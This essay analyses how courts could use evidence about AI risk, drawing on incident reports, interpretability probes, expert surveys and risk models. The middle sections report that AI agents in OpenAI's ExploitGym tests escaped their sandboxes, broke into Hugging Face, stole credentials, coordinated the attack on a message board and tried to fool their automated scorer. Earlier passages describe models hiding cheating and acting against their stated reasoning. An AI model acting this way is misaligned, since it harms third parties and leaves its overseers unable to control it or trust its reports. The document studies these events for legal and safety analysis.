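Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a copy of the same system, and each copy has a 1% chance of causing a $20 million loss. If the copies fail independently, about ten hospitals will have losses, totaling around $200 million, and almost never will more than 25. If all the copies fail together or not at all, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $20 billion loss. The expected loss is $200 million either way, but only the $20 billion loss exceeds the roughly $10 billion that Weil thinks insurance can cover.

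If copies of a system tend to fail together, assuming that they fail independently overstates the chance of at least one failure and understates the chance of a mass failure. A developer accused of risking a catastrophe would want the jury to assume independence. The patients would look for a common trigger, such as by testing whether the system lied whenever recruitment fell behind schedule. Real systems probably fall somewhere between failing independently and all failing at once, and repeated tests with the same trigger would show where.

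### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's own account of its conduct is weak evidence. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A model's written reasoning can also mislead. In one run that Phan and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and opened the file in its next action.

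The written record of a model's reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of AI models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe these numbers in English and another to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. This method revealed Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and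 does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

A simpler tool, a probe, detects a pattern of activations that tends to accompany a particular behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of cheating that probes can detect, though Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in their success. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes less encouraging earlier work, in which teams that mapped the same model got different results and attempts to use such maps to detect lies generally did no better than simpler methods.

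Lindsey's December 2026 update describes internal readings as useful for monitoring models and for investigating misconduct afterward, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A court could reasonably use them to support other evidence. If the logs show the recruiting system sending false messages, and an internal reading suggests that the system internally represented them as false, an innocent mistake is less likely. Under the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, a developer might also offer such readings to rebut the presumption that its system acted with intent.

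A probe's reading is much weaker evidence when no other evidence supports it. Suppose a probe flags 90% of deceptive runs and 2% of honest ones. If 1% of runs are deceptive, then among 10,000 runs it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 198, so only about 31% of its warnings will be right. If other evidence had already put the chance of deception in a particular run at 50%, a warning from the same probe would raise it to about 98%. An expert who presents a reading should therefore give the probe's error rates, measured on tasks like the one in the lawsuit.

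Measuring those error rates on long agent tasks is difficult. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with large models in complex settings. It also describes the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could not question the main model involved because it was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. Investigators can rerun a model or read its internals only if the developer has preserved it.

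## What recorded incidents show

In laboratory tests, researchers give a system a chance to misbehave and observe what it does. Real incidents are closer to the evidence a court usually hears because they involve victims, dates and repair bills. The best-documented incident so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

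### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as developers often do in such tests.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents working on the tasks. About 1,200 of them left each other messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available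 to the public.

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI lists what the agents reached between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords or keys for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also copied a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They went from one worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

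Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered the public models and datasets on its site. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster by July 19.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's staff realized on July 20 that their agents were probably the intruders, and the company said so publicly on July 21.

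They had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The team's observation did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
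| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | They rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | They stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led the company to respond sooner. Security analysts took a similar view in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). That reading would help a plaintiff, because jurors can easily judge an ignored warning.

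OpenAI would reply that the agents used software flaws nobody knew about, and that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't grasp the importance of the message board. In a negligence case, what employees learn at work usually counts as the company's knowledge, so the leaders' ignorance would not help OpenAI much. It would help more against punitive damages, which in California depend on what the company's managers did or approved.

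A plaintiff would also have to show that reasonable care would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has supplied some evidence of this by saying that the software it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove carelessness by pointing to safety improvements made after an accident. But in July OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, though not on these tests.

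The estimate of more than a day still needs checking. OpenAI used what it learned from the break-in to improve its monitors, so an expert should run the July version on the July transcripts. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the on-call staff let the run continue.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answers they needed. After reading a research paper about the test, they reasoned that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by hacking the company.

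The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If OpenAI knew of this estimate before July, a plaintiff could argue that it should have expected the agents to look for ways to cheat.

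OpenAI attributes the attack to "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings, and that such tampering had increased during one training run. The transcripts support the word "misaligned". The agents' instructions allowed only one way of attacking the assigned software, and agents attacked Hugging Face after writing that it was outside the scope of their task. One agent hesitated to do unauthorized harm, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

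METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was careless. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from July 7 to July 13. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from what they published. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing. It says it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions.

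METR has also called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR suggests experiments that remove parts of a model's training data to see how its behavior changes. In a lawsuit, the results could help show which of the developer's choices caused the misconduct.

### Escapes and misconfigured tests

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had intruded into outside organizations three times. It first blamed misconfigured tests and later also blamed flaws in the models' alignment.

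A test can be misconfigured, for example, if the people who set it up leave open an internet connection they meant to close. A model can then reach a real company without breaking through any barrier. If its instructions describe every computer it finds as part of the exercise, it might attack that company by mistake. Jurors would need to know whether the model recognized that its target was real and carried on anyway.

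An escape is stronger evidence of misalignment than an incident in a misconfigured test, because the system has to work around a barrier its developer put there. It is also stronger evidence of capability, because it shows that the barrier failed against that system. A misconfigured test doesn't show whether a properly closed connection would have stopped the system.

The comparison often reverses for negligence. Checking that a test is offline takes little effort, and jurors would easily understand a failure to do it. An escape through a flaw nobody had discovered is harder to blame on the developer, at least the first time. OpenAI can make only limited use of this point because its agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal system in June, so by July it had good reason to doubt its barriers.

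The harm would look the same to a victim whether the model broke out of its sandbox or the sandbox was already open. Either way, an organization whose files the model copied must investigate and repair the damage.

### What the counts can support

The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts during its own hacking tests. Set beside the other cases, the figure looks alarming:

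| What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 intrusions (Anthropic) | 141,006 evaluation runs | 0.002%, or 1 in 47,000 |
| 19 unsanctioned actions (UK AI Security Institute) | 122 attempts | 16% |
| About 700 attackers (OpenAI) | Tens of thousands of agents | Roughly 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Agents that joined the attack (OpenAI) | 533 agents already active on the message board | Over 90% |

The institute's rate is about 7,300 times Anthropic's, a gap that chance cannot explain. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 10% to 23% for the institute and one in 228,000 to one in 16,000 for Anthropic.

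Differences in what the two organizations counted explain much more of the gap. The institute counted actions that testers had not approved, a far broader category than the intrusions into other people's computers that Anthropic counted. The institute's 122 attempts were also all hacking tests, where a system has both the tools and a reason to overstep, while many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may have given the model no opportunity to attack anyone. If only one run in 1,000 had an open connection and a real target within reach, the rate among those runs would be three in 141, or about 2%.

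The last two rows come from a single event. The 0.7% to 3.5% is roughly the chance that an agent starting one of these tests would end up in the attack. The 90% is the chance that an agent would join once it was on the message board and the attack had begun. Both figures are correct, but OpenAI's lawyers would prefer the lower one and a plaintiff's lawyers would prefer the higher. The higher figure is the relevant one for a juror who wants to know what would happen if many copies of the model could talk to one another.

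Safeguards also change the rate. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The July rates are therefore a better guide to the risk in OpenAI's internal work than to the risk for an ordinary ChatGPT user.

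Incident records, like the studies that set out to cause failures, are most useful in court for proving that a danger was foreseeable. One documented case is enough for that, even if nobody knows how often the system was used. Incident counts can also help compare one company's record before and after a precaution, provided the company looked for incidents equally hard in both periods. They cannot show how likely a different system in a different setting is to do something worse.

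### Incidents that nobody found or disclosed

Every count of incidents leaves out those nobody noticed. After the break-in, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar activity. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) puts the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations.

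A notice does not mean that anyone suffered a loss. OpenAI sends one if an agent got around its controls without authorization or disrupted a third party's service, and it leans toward sending one if it isn't sure that the data an agent saw was meant to be public. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face case is still the most severe OpenAI has found.

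Four of the notices went to Australian government agencies. OpenAI's agents had accessed the agencies' websites without authorization in June, in one case while researching how much the government spends per person on drugs for skin conditions. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told the agencies between September 10 and 24. It says the agents did not access any individual's medical or criminal records. An agency that learns of an intrusion three months later may have deleted the logs it would need to check that claim.

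Companies also choose what to make public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed an episode that outside researchers later uncovered. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) describes further traces that outsiders found, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

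If two groups search for incidents separately, an expert can estimate how many both have missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose OpenAI finds 100 affected websites, outsiders find 20, and ten are on both lists. OpenAI found half of the websites that the outsiders found, which suggests that it found about half of all affected websites. The total would then be around 200, and both groups would have missed about 90. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both groups mostly find websites where agents left public traces, the lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low.

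Jurors should also be careful about comparing companies by the number of incidents they report, because that number depends on how thoroughly each company searched. Suppose one developer searches all its records and finds 30 incidents, while another searches a tenth of its records and finds five. If the records it searched were typical, the second company has had about 50 incidents, more than the first, even though it reported one-sixth as many. To compare the two, a plaintiff would need documents showing how thoroughly each company searched.

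Public databases of AI incidents collect such cases with dates, which can help show what a developer should have known and when. They are less useful for measuring frequency, because they depend on what companies and journalists make public and don't record how many systems ran without incident. Their categories also don't match a court's needs. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database run by a group of mostly rich countries, classifies reports of further escapes as a "hazard" instead of an "incident", on the ground that no harm had yet resulted. An expert who searched only for incidents would miss this entry, even though Weil's proposal depends on near misses.

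### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI in any case reported by early December 2026, and neither company has announced a settlement. Other parties have filed the lawsuits so far.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 over a break-in at Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and to make the company change how it develops AI. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the break-in. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court will not have to value Hugging Face's losses, because Hugging Face is not a party, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging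 Face system breach incident* notes.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The request also alleges that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating "tens of thousands of instances" of AI products getting around their controls. OpenAI's record could therefore include one severe break-in, more than 100 notices or a share of tens of thousands of instances, depending on what counts as an incident.

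Florida was one of 15 states whose attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, in a letter that Mack (2026) reported on August 3 in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents and data, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show that they were safe. A preservation demand matters in later lawsuits because a court can penalize a company that destroys evidence after receiving one.

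The Pennsylvania announcement also says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the main model was for internal research only. The difference matters because an American products liability claim probably would not cover a model that OpenAI never supplied to anyone.

The European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was officially still assessing the companies' replies.

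The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these tests, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. An investigation might uncover documents that a plaintiff could use to prove carelessness, but a fine would not help a court estimate Hugging Face's losses.

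### What Hugging Face could claim

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI. Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses, so the amounts below are invented to show how a jury might estimate those losses.

| Loss | Evidence that would establish it | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the break-in | Staff time records, experts' invoices, computing bills | $1.5 million |
| Repairing systems and replacing credentials | Work orders, lists of affected machines | $1 million |
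| Dealing with exposed data | Access logs, notices to customers, proof of misuse | $300,000 |
| Lost business | Records of outages, canceled contracts, earlier sales | $200,000 |
| Total | | $3 million |

The costs of the investigation and repairs would be the easiest to prove, though the parties would still argue over them. OpenAI could say that Hugging Face would have paid its own employees anyway. It could also refuse to pay for any repair that made Hugging Face's security better than it was before the attack.

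Exposed data is harder to value. The agents read some private datasets and placed portions of them in public areas of the site. A private set of test questions can lose much of its value once the answers leak, but the test's maker bears that loss, not Hugging Face. If nobody outside OpenAI's swarm opened the files, a jury might award only the cost of the investigation that established this.

The choice of legal claim could matter more than any of these amounts. A negligence claim might fail because the losses were purely financial. Hugging Face might have a better chance under California's anti-hacking law, which LASST also invokes and which lets the owner of a computer system recover what it reasonably spent checking whether an intruder had altered or damaged anything. But the law applies to those who access a system knowingly and without permission. The agents' transcripts contain plenty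 of evidence that they recognized their access was unauthorized, while OpenAI's staff apparently did not know about it. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts.

OpenAI might also argue that others share the blame. The agents gained some of their access through credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed online, and some through flaws in Hugging Face's software. A jury could reduce the award if it found Hugging Face careless, but a flaw that nobody knew about is weak evidence of carelessness by either company.

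### Whether it was a warning shot

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major one and might be the last. A plaintiff would quote both, but neither uses the term as Weil does.

OpenAI could easily pay for the harm. A jury might still infer a risk of far greater harm from how it happened, depending on which details it finds most telling. The agents got past their developer's barriers, took over part of its network and went undetected by it for days. Together they achieved what METR thinks even a very long-lived agent would probably not have achieved alone. One agent passed its notes to a successor that could run for much longer, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A group that works this way can pursue a plan for longer than any of its members can, so measuring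 one agent's planning horizon would understate the danger.

However, the agents were trying to pass a test. METR's investigators saw agents plan to deceive the automated scorer but found no case in which an agent's stated aim was to deceive people. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and the attack faded. The agents' behavior looks more like that of the narrowly focused recruiting system in the drug trial than that of a system waiting until it can escape human control.

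The break-in is probably still a warning of worse incidents, because agents with a narrow aim can cause widespread damage. Many developers download models and data from Hugging Face. If tampering with those files had seemed useful for passing the test, the agents might have tried it, and the damage could have spread to companies with no connection to ExploitGym.

### Which figures would still be missing

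To calculate punitive damages Weil's way, a jury would have to find Hugging Face's share of all the compensable harm. Nobody has published what other organizations spent checking their systems, but if 100 of them each spent $30,000, their losses would equal Hugging Face's hypothetical $3 million, and Hugging Face's share would be 50%. If they each spent $5,000, its share would be about 86%.

The expected harm from catastrophes is far less certain. Under Weil's rule, the jury would estimate it as of when OpenAI decided to run the model, and July 7 is a natural date because OpenAI resumed the tests that day. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $1 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance is $1 billion. With a 50% share and average elasticity, Hugging Face would receive $500,000 in punitive damages in the first case and $500 million in the second. The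 reports on the break-in give a jury no good way to choose between these probabilities.

Recorded incidents help show what AI systems are capable of. A jury could reasonably find that these agents, working together without the usual safeguards, could break into a well-defended company. METR says it did not examine whether they would have done something much worse, or whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. Some agents refused on ethical grounds to attack Hugging Face, but they did not stop the others.

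The elasticity, meaning how much the risk of catastrophe falls when harms like this one are reduced, is also unknown. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented this break-in without much reducing the risk of catastrophe, as might other changes that only take away opportunities to cheat. Better barriers and monitors would probably have reduced both the chance of the break-in and the risk of catastrophe.

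An expert could learn more by repeating the July tests in a properly sealed environment and giving the research model opportunities to do greater harm. OpenAI says it has encrypted the model and restricted access to it, so the model still seems to be available as evidence, but a plaintiff would need a court order to use it.

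## Expert forecasts and risk models in court

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so experts cannot estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as they would with car crashes. They could instead cite surveys of specialists, build a risk model of the system or look at what insurers charge. The judge would then decide how much of this evidence the jury could hear.

### What specialists estimate

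In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up, so if one expert quoted the median and an opposing expert quoted the mean, both would be quoting the survey accurately, but their figures would differ about threefold.

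The result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people at a public event at Harvard who answered nearly the same question before it began. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they were not a typical group.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, giving probabilities only for the kinds they knew well. For AI misalignment, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at about 17% on average if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

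The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records on short-range predictions. The table shows how much the outcome being forecast varies between these studies.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No limit | 5% (median) |
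| Delphi panel, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from misalignment | To late 2030 | 17% (mean) |
| Institute's experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, because of AI | By 2030 | 0.08% (median) |
| Same experts, if AI progress is rapid | Same | By 2030 | 1% (median) |
| Same experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | By 2050 | 62% (median) |

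The Delphi panel's figure is about 200 times the lowest figure for 2030. Much of that gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The Delphi study counts a $100 billion loss with no deaths, while the institute's definition requires about 800 million deaths. Jurors learn very little from an expert's percentage unless the expert also gives them the definition.

The Delphi results are also easy to misuse. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%, so assuming independence would make the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues also describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

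The drop from 17% to 9% is weak evidence for a plaintiff's claim that precautions would have nearly halved the risk. The researchers deliberately left the precautions vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones. They also asked about what companies and governments do in general, so the answers are of little use in estimating the effect of one developer's failure to use a monitor.

### How accurate forecasters have been

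In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that they badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and it reached that level in July 2025.

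This doesn't prove that they also underestimated the chance of catastrophe. People who expect faster progress may also expect better safeguards. The institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a lawyer can't use an expert's good short-range record to show that the expert is right about long-term risk.

The specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. As individuals, neither group beat simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a panel's figure to a single hired expert's. Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, so jurors probably shouldn't substitute their own forecasts.

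### From the whole industry to one system

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. If the drug-trial patients called him as a witness, the jury could not learn from that forecast how dangerous the recruiting system was.

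A forecast that rates the risk as "high" across every AI system any company might build by late 2029 doesn't give jurors a number for the risk from one system. Even a numerical forecast would have to be divided among all those systems. Suppose an expert put the chance of a takeover at 10%, with nine-tenths of that risk coming from systems nobody has built yet and the rest coming equally from 100 systems already in use. Each existing system would then have a 0.01% chance of causing a takeover. If a takeover would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm from one existing system would be $100 million. A juror who applied the full 10% to one of them, such as a recruiting system, would get $100 billion, which is a thousand times too much.

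The recruiting system might also be far more or less dangerous than average, and only evidence about that system can show which. The forecast's date also matters because, if the developer released the system in 2025, a forecast from late 2026 draws on information the developer could not have had.

Christiano's reasons may be more useful to a court than his forecast. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. An expert can investigate whether the developer trained the recruiting system this way and whether the system tries to fool its graders.

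### A risk model of one pathway

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a meltdown at a nuclear plant that has never had one. They describe a way the plant could fail, break it into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for AI systems. The following example shows how an expert might apply it to the recruiting system. The probabilities are invented.

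The expert first records the exact version of the system, its tools and safeguards, and the period the estimate covers. An estimate for Weil's proposal would cover the system as the developer released it.

The expert then works through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, the expert imagines the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holds everything else fixed and looks for new dangers. These include harm the system could do through skill or by mistake.

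If the item is skill at hacking, the expert writes out a pathway from that skill to a disaster. In this pathway, the system is short of patients for the trial, so it breaks into a medical records service that many hospitals share and changes people's histories so that they qualify. The false histories reach the hospitals, doctors prescribe the wrong drugs, and about 5,000 people die. The expert also works backward from the deaths to look for causes that the first version missed.

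The workbook has six levels of severity. Level 3 starts at 700 deaths and level 4 at 40,000, so this disaster, with 5,000 deaths, belongs in level 3. But at $10 million per death the loss is $50 billion, which puts it in level 4, because level 4 starts at $40 billion in damage. A good cross-examiner would notice that all the other thresholds up to level 5 value a death at $10 million, which suggests that the $40 billion is a misprint for $400 billion.

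Next the expert estimates the chance of each step:

| Step | Possible evidence | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| The system can break into the records service | Hacking tests on a copy of the service | 20% |
| It tries to | Repeated runs in which recruitment falls behind | 5% |
| False histories reach hospitals before anyone notices | The service's audit records and past errors | 20% |
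| About 5,000 people die | Research on prescribing errors, doctors' opinions | 10% |

The chance of the whole pathway is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

Test results seldom translate directly into these percentages. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The expert would treat the 30% as partial evidence, consider how the test differed from real use, and write down the reasons for the final figure.

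One in 5,000 falls in the workbook's band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Combined with severity level 3, that gives a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. If several people make the assessment, they estimate separately and compare their reasons where they disagree. They then keep the highest estimate that is still justified after the discussion.

A court would need the underlying numbers, because the risk level is too coarse for calculating damages. A one in 5,000 chance of $50 billion in harm is an expected harm of $10 million, but at $10 million per death, the same two bands would cover anything from $700,000 to $400 million. The workbook also reports the highest risk level among the pathways, while Weil's formula uses the sum of the expected harm from all of them. Keeping the highest estimate is sensible when engineers are deciding whether to add a safeguard, but a court that always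 did so would overcharge developers on average.

The method helps in court mainly because it exposes the reasoning. The developer's expert can challenge the 5% estimate specifically, and if reruns of the system suggest 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $1 million. The last two steps are harder to test because nobody can run an experiment in which hospitals treat patients based on false medical histories.

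Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates of unprecedented disasters are subjective and may not be reproducible. They also stress that the people making the estimates need independent incentives. An expert paid by one side does not easily meet that condition, so a judge might prefer to appoint a neutral one.

### What a federal judge would let the jury hear

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, and uses reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case.

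The Supreme Court explained how to judge reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit by families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. Judges can consider whether the method can be tested and has been, how often it goes wrong, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. The testimony must also fit the question the jury has to answer. Later decisions required judges to check the reliability of all expert testimony, made the list of factors flexible, and let judges exclude an opinion that goes too far beyond its data. Some state courts look mainly at general acceptance.

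The table applies these factors to three kinds of evidence about an AI system. The last row is a prediction.

| | Capability score | Misbehavior rate | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Others can repeat the tasks | Others can rerun the system if the developer kept it | Nobody can test the whole pathway |
| Error rate | Measurable, sometimes large | Measurable, apart from scoring mistakes | Unknown |
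| Review | Outside statisticians have reanalyzed METR's data | Published for standard tests, seldom for a one-off reconstruction | Published surveys and methods, but no check of their accuracy on catastrophes |
| Acceptance | Wide use, with disputes over meaning | Wide use, with results that vary by test | Experts disagree enormously |
| Likely ruling | Admit | Admit if the test resembles the real setting | Exclude as proof of this system's risk |

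A judge would probably admit a capability score as evidence of what the system could do, even if its margin of error were wide, and the developer could raise that on cross-examination. The expert could testify only about what the test measured.

A misbehavior rate is well supported if the expert measured it by rerunning the recruiting system with the drug company's own tools and instructions, because the other side can repeat the experiment. A rate from a public test for cheating fits the case less well, and the judge might admit it only to show that a safer model was available.

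A survey figure for AI catastrophe has the worst problem with fit, because even a flawless survey would measure what experts believe about AI in general. Applying that figure to one system requires assumptions like those in the takeover example. The pathway model addresses the system at issue, but its final number depends on steps that nobody has measured. A judge might let the expert describe the pathway and the tests behind its first two steps, but exclude the one-in-5,000 figure.

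Federal judges can also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. That risk is serious here because talk of human extinction could make jurors want to punish a company regardless of the probability. A judge might still let the plaintiff use the same surveys for a narrower purpose, such as proving that the developer had heard of the danger, since that doesn't depend on whether the percentages are right.

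Whether a risk estimate is relevant also depends on the legal claim. In an ordinary claim for compensation, the chance of a catastrophe that never happened is mostly irrelevant, but it becomes relevant if, as Ramakrishnan argues, releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent. If a state enacted Weil's proposal, the jury would have to decide how likely such a catastrophe was, and a judge who excluded every estimate would make the law unusable. The legislature could avoid this by specifying in advance which method experts should use.

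### Estimates that come from a machine

A party might offer an AI system's estimate instead of a human expert's. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave.

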